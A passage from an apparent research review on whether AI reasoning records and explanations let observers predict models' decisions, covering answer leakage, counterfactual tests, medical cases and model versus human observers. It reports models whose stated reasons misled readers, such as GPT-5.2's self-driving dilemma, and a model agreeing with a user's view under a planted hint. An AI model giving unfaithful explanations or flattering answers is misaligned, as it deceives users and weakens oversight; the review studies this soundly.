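Finding every leak is also difficult. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) used automatic detectors to find leaks in partial records, then recomputed its scores without credit for records that leaked. On hand-labelled sentences, the detectors' F1 scores were 0.82 for maths, 0.75 for science questions and 0.70 for law school admission questions. F1 accounts for both missed leaks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector for a predictability test must also look for the system's decision rather than the correct answer, or it will miss every leak in a record that leads to a mistake.

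### Cutting the record short

An experimenter can instead cut off the record before its conclusion. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the reasoning of stronger models into ten parts. They gave weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on, and made them answer immediately each time. They looked at problems that the stronger model got right, where predicting its decision means giving the correct answer.

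On problems from the American maths competition AIME, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer, so the models were extracting it rather than following the argument. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions about specialist knowledge, 64.4% came before the text stated the answer. Much of this success seems to have come from what the models already knew rather than from the reasoning, because they differed in accuracy before reading any of it and largely kept the same ranking as they read more. Medical exam questions resemble MMLU-Pro more than AIME, so cutting off the reasoning on a medical question before it states the answer may prevent extraction but leave a score that mainly reflects what the weaker model already knew.

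Whether the observer may reason before answering also matters. When Cheng and colleagues let the weaker models continue reasoning before they answered, 88% of the first correct answers on AIME came before the text had stated the answer. The models used the partial record as a hint and worked out the answer themselves. An observer allowed to do this is partly solving the problem, and might solve it correctly where the system went wrong.

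### Asking for a prediction at each step

An experimenter can ask for a prediction after every step instead of cutting the reasoning at one place. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) does this with the model itself, stopping its reasoning after each step and making it answer immediately. The resulting answers, $A_0, A_1, \ldots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning, show when the decision changes.

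*Concise-9B* (2026) forced models to answer at regular intervals during their reasoning to find the point after which the answer no longer changed. About two thirds of the reasoning came after that point in records that ended with a correct answer, and 59% in records that ended with a wrong one. Models often announced their answer well after it had settled. Forced answers matched the final answer 65% to 86% of the time before the announcement and 93% to 100% of the time after it. Cutting a record just before the announcement therefore removes the stated answer, but the model has often already decided by then.

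The model's forced answers show when it has settled on a decision, and an outside observer's predictions show when a reader can tell what the decision will be. If the observer predicts the decision before the model has settled on it, the observer is probably relying on general knowledge. If the model settles long before the observer can predict the decision, the text in between did not reveal what the model was going to do.

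A partial record can also point to the wrong option because that option is the one under discussion. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examined the internal states of a small reasoning model just before it first mentioned an option that it would not choose. A program reading those states could identify the option about to be mentioned in 79% of cases but the final choice in only 30%, not far above the 25% expected by chance. The paper treats this as supporting evidence rather than a firm result. Readers of the text could be misled in the same way. In the nosebleed case, for example, the first drug proposed was not the one chosen.

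### Leaks in medical records

None of these experiments used medical records like those of Hong and colleagues, but their migraine case shows how hard the remedies would be to apply. Deleting the graph's final box, which names propranolol, leaves the solver's list of surviving arguments, where propranolol is the only drug proposed. Deleting the list as well leaves the dialogue, which recommends propranolol repeatedly. Deleting those recommendations would also remove the comparison with verapamil, which is the only reason for choosing one drug over the other. Replacing the drug names with letters would not reliably hide the answer, since an observer who knows medicine can tell which drug treats both migraine and tremor.

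Long records also have more places to leak. Suppose each passage has a 5% chance of giving away the decision, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* passages does so is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

This probability is 26% for a record with six passages and 87% for one with 40. Real passages aren't independent, but length alone could give a dialogue between agents an advantage over a short explanation. Length may account for some of the difference between ArgMed-Agents' 0.91 and the 0.68 for GPT-4's direct answers.

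Hong and colleagues could investigate this without new records by having their observer predict each decision four times, after the proposals, the objections, the comparisons and the final box. If the predictions improved mainly after the comparisons, that would suggest that the observer was relying on the arguments. If they improved mainly after the final box, the observer would just be reading the answer.

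## Does the record help predict decisions on new cases?

A record that contains only "so the answer is B" reveals the decision in one case but doesn't help an observer predict the next. In new-case prediction, the experimenter can show the observer the first decision with or without the record, so stating that decision in the record adds no information. To be useful, the record has to contain information about how the system decides that also applies to other cases.

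Mayne and colleagues used patients like the following. A man in his forties has chest pain that isn't typical of heart trouble. His cholesterol, blood pressure and resting electrocardiogram (ECG) are normal, but during exercise the ST segment of his ECG is flat, which can be a sign of poor blood supply to the heart. Suppose a model decides that he doesn't have heart disease. One invented record of its reasoning is "His cholesterol, blood pressure and resting ECG are normal." Another is "The flat ST segment would be worrying in an older man, but not at his age."

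If only the patient's age is changed, to 65, the model might decide that he does have heart disease. Someone who had read about the normal results would expect no change, because the results are still normal, while someone who had read the remark about age would expect the decision to change. Both records would probably have earned the point in same-case prediction, since both lead to "no". The remark about age could also have been false. If the model had still decided against heart disease at age 65, the remark would have misled the observer, and same-case prediction would not have revealed that.

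### Precision and generality

Current work builds on the study by Chen and colleagues that included the question about BLTs in Casablanca. They had language models read each explanation and write related questions. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks. If the explanation were "Omnivores can eat meat", it would imply no answer to that question, so the researchers would drop it. For general-knowledge questions, they kept 59% of the related questions that the language models wrote.

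Let *C* be the set of questions they kept for one explanation, $\hat{d}(x')$ the observer's guess about question $x'$, and $d(x')$ the model's actual answer. *Precision* is the share of correct guesses:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C}\mathbf{1}[\hat{d}(x') = d(x')]$$

*Generality* measures how varied the questions are. If $\alpha(x', x'')$ is the similarity of two questions, generality is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

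$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''}\alpha(x', x'')$$

The claim that humans don't eat meat is more general than the claim that Muslims don't eat pork because it bears on more varied questions. Scoring explanations on precision alone would favour those that are safe because they cover almost nothing. In practice, generality and precision were uncorrelated.

To check that bad explanations would score low on precision, the researchers made the models justify the opposite answer to questions they had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. Random guessing would give about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the forced explanations led to worse predictions than guessing.

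With normal explanations, precision on the general-knowledge questions was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. It was higher, at 85% to 93%, when the models had to pick the better of two replies to an online post, although the models got more of those choices wrong. Precision barely correlated with plausibility (about 0.02). Inconsistent ratings can't explain this, because the raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38.

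Precision was 80%, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how well observers would do without the explanation. Observers may have been able to guess many of the answers from general knowledge.

### Patients who differ in one or two details

Mayne and colleagues measured that baseline by testing 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Three datasets concern heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The other four concern employees who might resign, people's incomes, bank customers and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers. Except in the moral dilemmas, both cases in a pair come from the dataset and differ in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.

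Five language models acted as observers, four of which were also among the 18 models whose decisions were being predicted. On average, the observers correctly predicted between 64% and 75% of a model's decisions on the new cases without its explanation, and between 70% and 82% with it. The normalised gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement, was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the models with the highest gains, explanations reduced the observers' total errors by about a third, though they also caused some new errors. Hong and Roth also reported positive results in a January 2026 study with people.

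Larger models did better only up to a point. In the Qwen 3 family, the normalised gain rose from 11% for the smallest model to 36% for the largest. But Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had the highest gain of all, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 28%. Letting models reason for longer made little difference.

Many of the decisions that observers learned to predict were wrong. The six Qwen models diagnosed heart disease correctly in 49% to 59% of cases, hardly better than chance. Explanations improved predictions by 12 percentage points when the models' stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, even though the high-confidence answers were less often correct.

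### Explanations from other models

An explanation might improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with how the model decides. When the model gave the same answer to both cases, observers without the explanation wrongly predicted a different answer 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the observer. With the explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. Almost any confident explanation could have this effect by making the original answer seem more settled.

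Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a different family of models. The replacement always came from a model that had given the same answer to the original case. The table shows the normalised gains for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Other model's explanation | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
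| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped observers predict its decisions more than another model's explanation did, and the differences are too consistent to be chance. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would resign. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the employee had joined, while Claude also pointed to low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the new case, the employee had been there longer and was better educated, and the two models disagreed. All five observers predicted each model's decision correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

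Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage was larger than average for breast cancer and heart disease, which is encouraging for medicine. But explanations from other models still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was not specific to the model they were predicting. Models may weigh the same facts in similar ways, in which case one model's explanation would fit another's answer. Or any sensible explanation may make observers less likely to expect a change. Swapping explanations can't separate these possibilities. An explanation that only restates the answer would be a useful further control, because it could make observers less likely to expect a change without telling them which facts mattered.

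### Explanations that mislead every observer

All five observers made the wrong prediction with the explanation in about 6% to 9% of pairs for the commercial models and in 15% for the smallest Qwen model. These figures include pairs that observers would have got wrong without the explanation, so they probably overstate how often the explanation caused the error.

In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Continuing straight would kill four men, and swerving would kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

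Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average normalised gain of 6.0%, and most on diabetes, with 42.8%. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations made predictions worse. The normalised gain for Gemma 3 12B on the moral dilemmas was −30%.

In the breast cancer cases, misleading explanations were 1.8 times as common when the new patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. Changes in tumour grade, which influenced the models' decisions most, had no such effect. So an explanation can be unreliable about a lesser factor even when it is reliable about the most important one.

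### Which kind of record helps most?

Mayne and colleagues also compared the Qwen models' explanations with the chains of thought the models wrote before answering. Both helped predict decisions on new cases, but the explanations helped more. The chains of thought were over five times as long, averaging 722 words, and the models had not written them to tell a reader which features mattered.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) reports the opposite. It tested three small models on 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage, with GPT-5 mini as the observer. Besides the models' own writing, the study tested *feature attributions*, which come from altering parts of the input and measuring which ones most affect the answer. A fixed template turned these into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows how much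 each kind of record raised the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly.

| Record | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

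Pointing the observer to the right sentence helped more than the model's own post-hoc explanation. Rewording the evidence in more fluent English removed most of the benefit, so the benefit did not come from readability.

The large gains for chain of thought may come from answer leakage between cases. The record can already contain the fact that settles the new question, so the observer doesn't need to infer a general rule. In one of the paper's examples, the new question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought in the record includes the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, so the observer correctly predicts that the model will give no answer. This kind of leakage can easily happen when both questions are about the same short passage.

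Chains of thought also helped predict the answers of models that hadn't written them. Those from Meta's Llama 3 raised the rate of exact predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. Much of their value therefore came from what they showed about the passage.

Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations, so there is little basis for calling either kind better in general. Because the patients in the heart disease pairs share most of their features, an observer needs a short list of the features that mattered. When the new case is a different question about the same passage, a long discussion of the passage is more likely to contain something relevant.

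### Unusual behaviour in everyday use

All these experiments use questions with only a few possible answers, or with short answers. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do with real users' requests and got a much less favourable result.

In their method, a language model acting as an investigator reads another model's responses, picks out something unexpected and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B described code that produces random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" was not the largest number it could produce. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

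An observer sees the conversation and a proposed edit, and predicts whether the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues tested five observers, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, on two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour. The observers predicted no better with the explanations than with the conversation alone.

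The researchers then trained the Qwen models to write explanations based on the investigators' findings. These explanations helped the weakest observers predict decisions but made the strongest observers' predictions worse. The trained models confidently named specific causes but were often wrong.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ, which seems right. A heart disease record lists 13 features, so an explanation that mentions four of them has a fair chance of including the one that changes, but a long conversation has no such list. Many of the behaviours are also mistakes, and a model that misreads code because of a misleading name is unlikely to give that name as its reason.

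They found no sign of special self-knowledge either. They trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. A model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. This test differs from swapping explanations, so it doesn't refute the advantage in the table above, but it is a reason not to assume the advantage exists everywhere.

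### Medical advice in free text

Doctors and patients usually want advice in sentences, which are hard to predict word for word, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) broke explanations into small pieces in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. For questions from a Taiwanese health website, some pieces describe the patient, such as "persistent nasal discharge", and others describe recommended actions. A new question counts only if it contains all the patient details in the explanation. Precision is the share of the explanation's recommended actions that appear in the model's new advice.

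GPT-4 Turbo's medical explanations had a precision of 0.51 when they were chains of thought and 0.59 when they were post-hoc. For news summaries, where the explanations describe what a summary should include, precision was 0.81 and 0.89 respectively. The medical explanations also applied to a narrower range of cases. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits tasks that depend on a skill, like summarising, better than tasks that depend on knowledge.

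The medical version was also harder to run. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions met the condition, while almost all the news articles did. The language model that divided up the explanations made mistakes in 13 of 30 medical ones. For instance, it classified "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom the patient had reported.

Part of the low precision may come from the scoring rule. In one of the paper's examples, someone has chest pain during exercise, and the model might recommend warming up and exercising less hard. If the person adds that they recently began taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead advise them to stop taking it. The rule counts the missing advice about warming up as a failure because all the original details are still there. But a doctor who read the first explanation wouldn't expect the advice to stay the same once the supplement was mentioned.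 Medical reasons normally hold only if nothing else important changes, and a fair test has to allow for this.

### How the new cases are chosen

The choice of new cases can determine what the test finds. Chen and colleagues generated theirs from the explanation, so the explanation is likely to apply to them, but this can hide what it leaves out. A language model that read only about the heart patient's normal cholesterol and blood pressure would probably vary those in the new cases. It would have no particular reason to change his age, so the test would miss that the explanation left age out. Mayne and colleagues took new cases from the data without looking at the explanations, so they could catch such omissions.

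Changing one feature at a time can produce impossible patients. When Mayne and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind on a breast cancer patient in her sixties, it changed her age to between 30 and 39 but still described her as having gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such a patient may result from the contradiction in the description more than from any rule the model normally follows.

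Mayne and colleagues also repeated their test for one model with new cases that differed from the original in up to one, three or five features. The normalised gain fell steadily as the limit rose, as one would expect, since a reason for one decision is most informative about similar patients. A high gain on similar cases therefore doesn't establish that an observer could predict the model's decision for an arbitrary new patient.

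Researchers can also select cases that are hard to predict. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, kept generated questions only if the observer and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the observer could not succeed by giving its own answer. The effects of the edits in the everyday conversations are hard to predict because the investigator thought each edit worth testing, so an observer can't dismiss even the ones that had no effect as obviously irrelevant.

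### What the observer already knows

Weak observers have more to gain from an explanation, as the tests by Mayne and colleagues showed. Simple arithmetic shows how the same record could even help one observer and harm another. Let *m* be the observer's accuracy without the record, *u* the share of wrong predictions that the record corrects, and *v* the share of right predictions that it spoils. Then

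$$\text{gain} = u(1-m) - vm$$

Suppose that seeing the record leads observers to correct a share *u* = 40% of their wrong predictions and to spoil a share *v* = 10% of their right ones. An observer whose initial accuracy *m* is 65% gains 7.5 points. One who starts at 90% loses 5 points, because they have few errors to correct and many correct predictions to spoil. The gain is zero when *m* equals *u*/(*u* + *v*), which is 80% here. In reality, *u* and *v* will differ between observers, but this is one possible explanation for why the trained explanations helped weak observers and hurt strong ones.

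Observers may also need knowledge that the record doesn't contain. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from the earlier study, a model compares weights to explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The same method applies, but the observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. Chen and colleagues told observers to follow the explanation where it was relevant and to use their own knowledge for the rest. This keeps the task manageable, but observers can still mispredict a model that follows its stated rule perfectly if the model has a fact wrong.

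Results vary so much between tasks partly because a record can cover more of the relevant information in some tasks than in others. Each diabetes case consists of eight listed features, so a record can cover most of what matters. Advice about chest pain draws on more medical knowledge than an explanation of one case could set out. The MedQA questions that Hong and colleagues used are probably more like the chest pain task, because a small change to the patient can introduce a drug interaction or a diagnosis that did not need to be in the original record.

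### Training models for the test

If new-case prediction measures something useful, developers could train models to do well on it. Hase and Potts rewarded chains of thought that let an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question. When none of the model's attempts allowed this, they had the model rewrite its reasoning until the observer could make the prediction, then trained it on the result.

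The method worked well for planted hints. The researchers added a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" to a question, and the observer had to predict the answer without that line. They combined the share of hint-driven answers that the observer detected with the rate of false alarms:

$$\sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Training raised this measure by about 35 points on general exam questions. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks not. Before training, the model agreed without giving her opinion as a reason. Afterwards, it still agreed, but wrote that the act would normally count as wrong and that it would "adjust my response to align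 with your perspective". Training a smaller model on exam questions with hints also improved the measure on MedQA, which it had not trained on.

When the new cases were ordinary related questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not at all on the general exam questions. On two of the datasets, observers improved about as much without reading the reasoning, because the models had become more consistent and their answers were easier to predict from the original answer alone. That consistency is welcome, but it doesn't make the record a better explanation. A raw accuracy score would hide this unless the accuracy observers reach without the reasoning is subtracted. Gains on cases with hints did not carry over to ordinary questions, or vice versa, so a model trained on one kind of new case may be no easier to predict on another.

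### A clinical version

Hong and colleagues' experiment could test predictions on new cases with few additions. The systems would decide on a changed version of each patient's case, and the observer would predict those decisions from the original question, decision and record. Most of the work would be in creating the changed cases.

Clinicians would need to choose the changes without seeing the records, so that the test could reveal omissions, and check that each new patient was medically possible. It would also help to separate changes that test the record from those that test medical knowledge. For the migraine patient, an experimenter could remove the tremor. The ArgMed-Agents dialogue gives the tremor as the reason for preferring propranolol to verapamil, so someone who has read it should see that this preference may no longer hold. Giving the patient asthma would instead test medical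 knowledge, because propranolol can trigger asthma attacks and a clinician would expect another drug whether or not the dialogue had mentioned this.

The test would have to report results separately for decisions that changed and decisions that stayed the same, because if a system gives the same answer in 80% of pairs, an observer who always predicts no change scores 0.8 without understanding the system. Giving observers an explanation from another system that made the same decision would show how much of the gain comes from the first system's own record. Repeated runs would show how much inconsistent answers limit the score.

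The test would also need more than 100 questions. Suppose the record corrects the observer's prediction in 10% of pairs and spoils it in 5%, for a gain of 0.05. Each pair contributes 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of $0.10 + 0.05 - 0.05^2 = 0.1475$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level, an experimenter needs

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.1475}{0.05^2} \approx 460$$

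pairs from different patients. Several changed versions of the same patient would count for less, because their results would tend to be similar.

The knowledge-based clinical decision support system might lose some of its advantage in such a test. Its trace is enough to determine the decision on the original patient, but it normally lists only the rules used for that patient. In the toy system for Lyme disease, changing the child's age from six to nine means that rule 2 no longer removes doxycycline. Two drugs are left, and rule 3 doesn't determine which one to prescribe. A real system would have another rule for this situation, but the six-year-old's trace would not include it because it wasn't used. An observer would need the whole set of rules to predict the new decision with certainty.

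## Can a language model stand in for a human reader?

Most explanations are meant for people, but in many of the studies above a language model made the predictions. Hong and colleagues replaced students with a fine-tuned model in the second version of their paper and still concluded that their method helps users. That conclusion follows only if a reasoning record helps a model about as much as it helps a person.

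### The case for model observers

Human readers are slow and expensive. When Hase and colleagues checked their model observer by making the same predictions themselves, they needed 1,800 responses to cover less than 1% of their data. A model can process the whole dataset, and its predictions don't get worse from fatigue or boredom. Developers can also use it during training to reward explanations that make decisions easy to predict, which would be impractical if a person had to read every draft.

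The best evidence that a model can do the job comes from Chen and colleagues. They had people and language models judge what an explanation implied about the answer to a related question, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of judgments that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and a person and 0.50 between two people. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 0.34. On the task of choosing between two replies to an online post, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly better (0.30) than people agreed with each other (0.27).

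Chen and colleagues defined the task unusually well. They hired people who had passed a qualifying test and asked them what the explanation logically implied, which left less room for hunches about how the model behaves. The result for online posts is also less impressive than it sounds, because the people hardly agreed with one another.

The study used human observers for the general-knowledge questions and GPT-4 for the posts. When GPT-4 was also the model being explained, it was predicting its own choices from its own explanations. It got 92% to 93% of them right, compared with 85% to 86% of GPT-3.5's choices. Some of that difference may come from GPT-4 using the same preferences to predict the choices as it used to make them. The switch from human observers to GPT-4 may also partly explain why precision was higher for the posts than for the general-knowledge questions.

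### Different readers, different gains

Even when a language model and a human make the same predictions, an explanation may not help both of them. Hase and colleagues compared how explanations affected their model observer and the researchers on their 600 cases. The table shows how often an explanation corrected a wrong prediction, made a correct one wrong, or made no difference.

| | Misled the person | No difference to the person | Helped the person |
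|---|---|---|---|
| Misled the model | 23 | 56 | 6 |
| No difference to the model | 29 | 278 | 49 |
| Helped the model | 5 | 104 | 50 |

Of the 159 explanations that helped the model, only 50 helped a person. Often the person could already predict the answer from the question alone. Most of the explanations that misled the model did not mislead the person. Some of the mismatch is noise, because different researchers made the predictions with and without the explanation. But people were also better at predicting people's answers, and models were better at predicting models' answers, by 12.83 percentage points on average.

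The model had trained on thousands of examples of the answers it was supposed to predict, while the researchers had no training period at all. An observer trained on a system's records, as Hong and colleagues' may have been, can also pick up cues that no clinician would notice. Suppose ArgMed-Agents tended to write longer arguments for the drug it ended up choosing. A model could learn this from a few hundred dialogues and use argument length to predict decisions. A clinician who reads one dialogue about one patient couldn't discover the pattern, and knowing it wouldn't help them understand the decision. An experimenter could test for such cues by removing the medical content from the records, keeping the layout, and checking whether the trained observer still predicts well.

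A language model also has the whole record in its input when it makes a prediction, while people forget and skim. The students in Hase and Bansal's experiment studied only 16 examples at a time, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned when they had to make predictions. If the deciding comparison comes near the end of an ArgMed-Agents dialogue, a doctor reading between appointments may never get that far, even though a model would have it available.

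### A controlled test with people

Hase and Bansal ran one of the first experiments to isolate how explanations affect people's predictions of a model's behavior. The 32 participants, students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions about two kinds of model, one for film reviews and one for incomes.

In one test, the students studied 16 cases with the model's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions on the new cases. In the other test, they saw a case, the model's decision on it and an altered version, and predicted the model's decision on the altered version, first without an explanation and then with one.

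The students never had to predict the model's decision on the case that an explanation was about, which prevented answer leakage. Half of the model's decisions were wrong, which kept the baseline low. The students also had to make a prediction for every case they were given, because an explanation that covers only a few easy cases would otherwise look better than it is.

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation. LIME, which lists the features that most influenced a decision and gives each a weight, improved predictions about income by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. Prototypes, which are similar cases that the model had used for comparison, improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points, also with a margin of about 9. The other three did not clearly help: a rule that nearly guarantees the decision, a series of edits that reverses it, and a combination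 of all the methods.

Even the two successes are uncertain. The paper groups the same responses by type of data and by type of test, which gives 20 estimates of improvement. About one of them would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

One example shows why the students' task was difficult. A model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model classified it as negative. The rule-based explanation for the original decision was just the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied and was no help in predicting the new decision. After the students had seen explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

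The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system had made its decision. The combined explanation got some of the highest ratings, although it did not clearly help students predict the system's decisions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction, and the range for income was almost the same. These results rule out a strong link between an explanation's rating and how much it helped, but a modest link is still possible.

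### More confident, hardly more accurate

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Pingjun Hong and Roth (2026) tested people and models on the same material. The people were 28 volunteer university students, most of whom used language models frequently. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second round, they did the same but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

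With the explanations, accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634 and average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38. These gains closed about 5% of the gap to perfect accuracy and about 65% of the gap to complete confidence.

The gain in accuracy could easily be zero. If each round consisted of 700 independent predictions, the standard error of the difference between two separate groups would be about 0.026. The same people answered both times, which should make the comparison more precise, but Hong and Roth do not report how many predictions changed. The rise in confidence is too large to dismiss as chance, but some of it may come from seeing the questions a second time. The study can't rule this out because nobody repeated the task without explanations.

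The follow-up questions came from seven sources. Three language models wrote some of them, and the rest were controlled edits of the original question. For example, one original question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. In the follow-up, an assumption was changed, and the question became whether they could if someone gave them the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. The table shows people's accuracy for each source. It also shows how often two model observers, the weaker GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1, made the same prediction as people when both the people and the models had seen the explanation.

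| Follow-up question | People, no explanation | People, with explanation | Agreement with weaker model | Agreement with stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Changed assumption | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Added facts | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
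| Replaced word | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Changed quantity | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.52 |

When the follow-up changed an assumption, people did worse than chance, and the explanation barely helped. A typical explanation gives reasons for the answer under the original conditions and doesn't cover different ones. One participant pointed out that the explanation applied "if all conditions align", but the follow-up had changed one.

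Explanations could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. In one case, the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would also judge police officers' work to be dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction. Hong and Roth describe such details as persuasive but not diagnostic, because they sound relevant but don't determine the model's next answer. A reader misled in this way is likely to feel more confident than before, which may partly explain why confidence and accuracy diverged.

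### Why the models seemed to gain so much more

The model observers improved far more than people did. Averaged over explanations from three language models, the weaker observer gained about 0.30 and the stronger about 0.15. With only model observers, the explanations would have looked very useful.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. People had to answer every question, but the models could decline, and declining counted as a mistake. A model's accuracy was therefore

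$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of questions attempted} \times \text{accuracy on those attempted}$$

On follow-ups written by GPT-4, the weaker observer attempted 57% of the questions without an explanation and got 84% of those right. With GPT-4's chain of thought as the explanation, it attempted 91% and got 88% of those right. Its accuracy over all questions rose from 0.48 to 0.81, mostly because it attempted more of them. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its accuracy would have risen from 0.69 to 0.85, a gain of 0.16 instead of 0.33. That is still much more than the 0.01 that people gained on this kind of question.

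Like the people's confidence, this model's answer rate rose much more than its accuracy on the questions it attempted. The extra questions may have been harder, so the comparison isn't exact. Requiring the models to answer every question would have made the two groups comparable. A few rows of the paper's results also contain impossible values, such as more correct answers than attempts, so the detailed results may be unreliable.

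Hong and Roth report that the weaker of their two observer models made the same prediction as people an average of 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger model averaged about 57% with or without them. With only two possible answers, people and a model would agree about half the time by chance, so 60% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.2. Chen and colleagues got a kappa of 0.49 on questions from the same dataset, but they left out questions that the explanation did not settle. A model may be a good substitute for people only when the explanation implies a clear answer and the reader doesn't have to use judgment.

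In most rows of the table, the weaker observer also agreed with people about as often as people were right. This would happen if the observer were usually right and most disagreements were people's mistakes. Its score would then show how much information the explanation contains, but overstate how much of it a person can use.

### Repeating the first answer

Hong and Roth also measured *anchoring*, the tendency of an observer to predict that the model will repeat its first answer, but only in the model observers. Explanations usually reduced anchoring, especially when the first answer had been wrong. In those cases, with GPT-4's explanations and follow-ups written by language models, observers predicted a repeat of the wrong answer 20 to 30 percentage points less often. The effect was much smaller for most of the edited questions, and with explanations from Llama 3.3, the stronger observer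 sometimes anchored slightly more.

Less anchoring on wrong answers, which Hong and Roth see as an improvement, makes an observer's predictions more accurate only when the model doesn't repeat its mistake. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake twice, an observer who corrects it loses a point that repeating the first answer would have earned. Less anchoring could mean that the observer understands the model better, or that the explanation has exposed the error and the observer has started answering the question instead of predicting GPT-4's answer.

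### Observers that ignore the system

Poché and colleagues studied this second possibility by having four small language models, as observers, predict the decisions of text classifiers. The classifiers identified, for example, the topic of a news story, the emotion in a comment or the occupation in a short biography. An observer could first receive 20 examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations. It then predicted the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts, which came without explanations.

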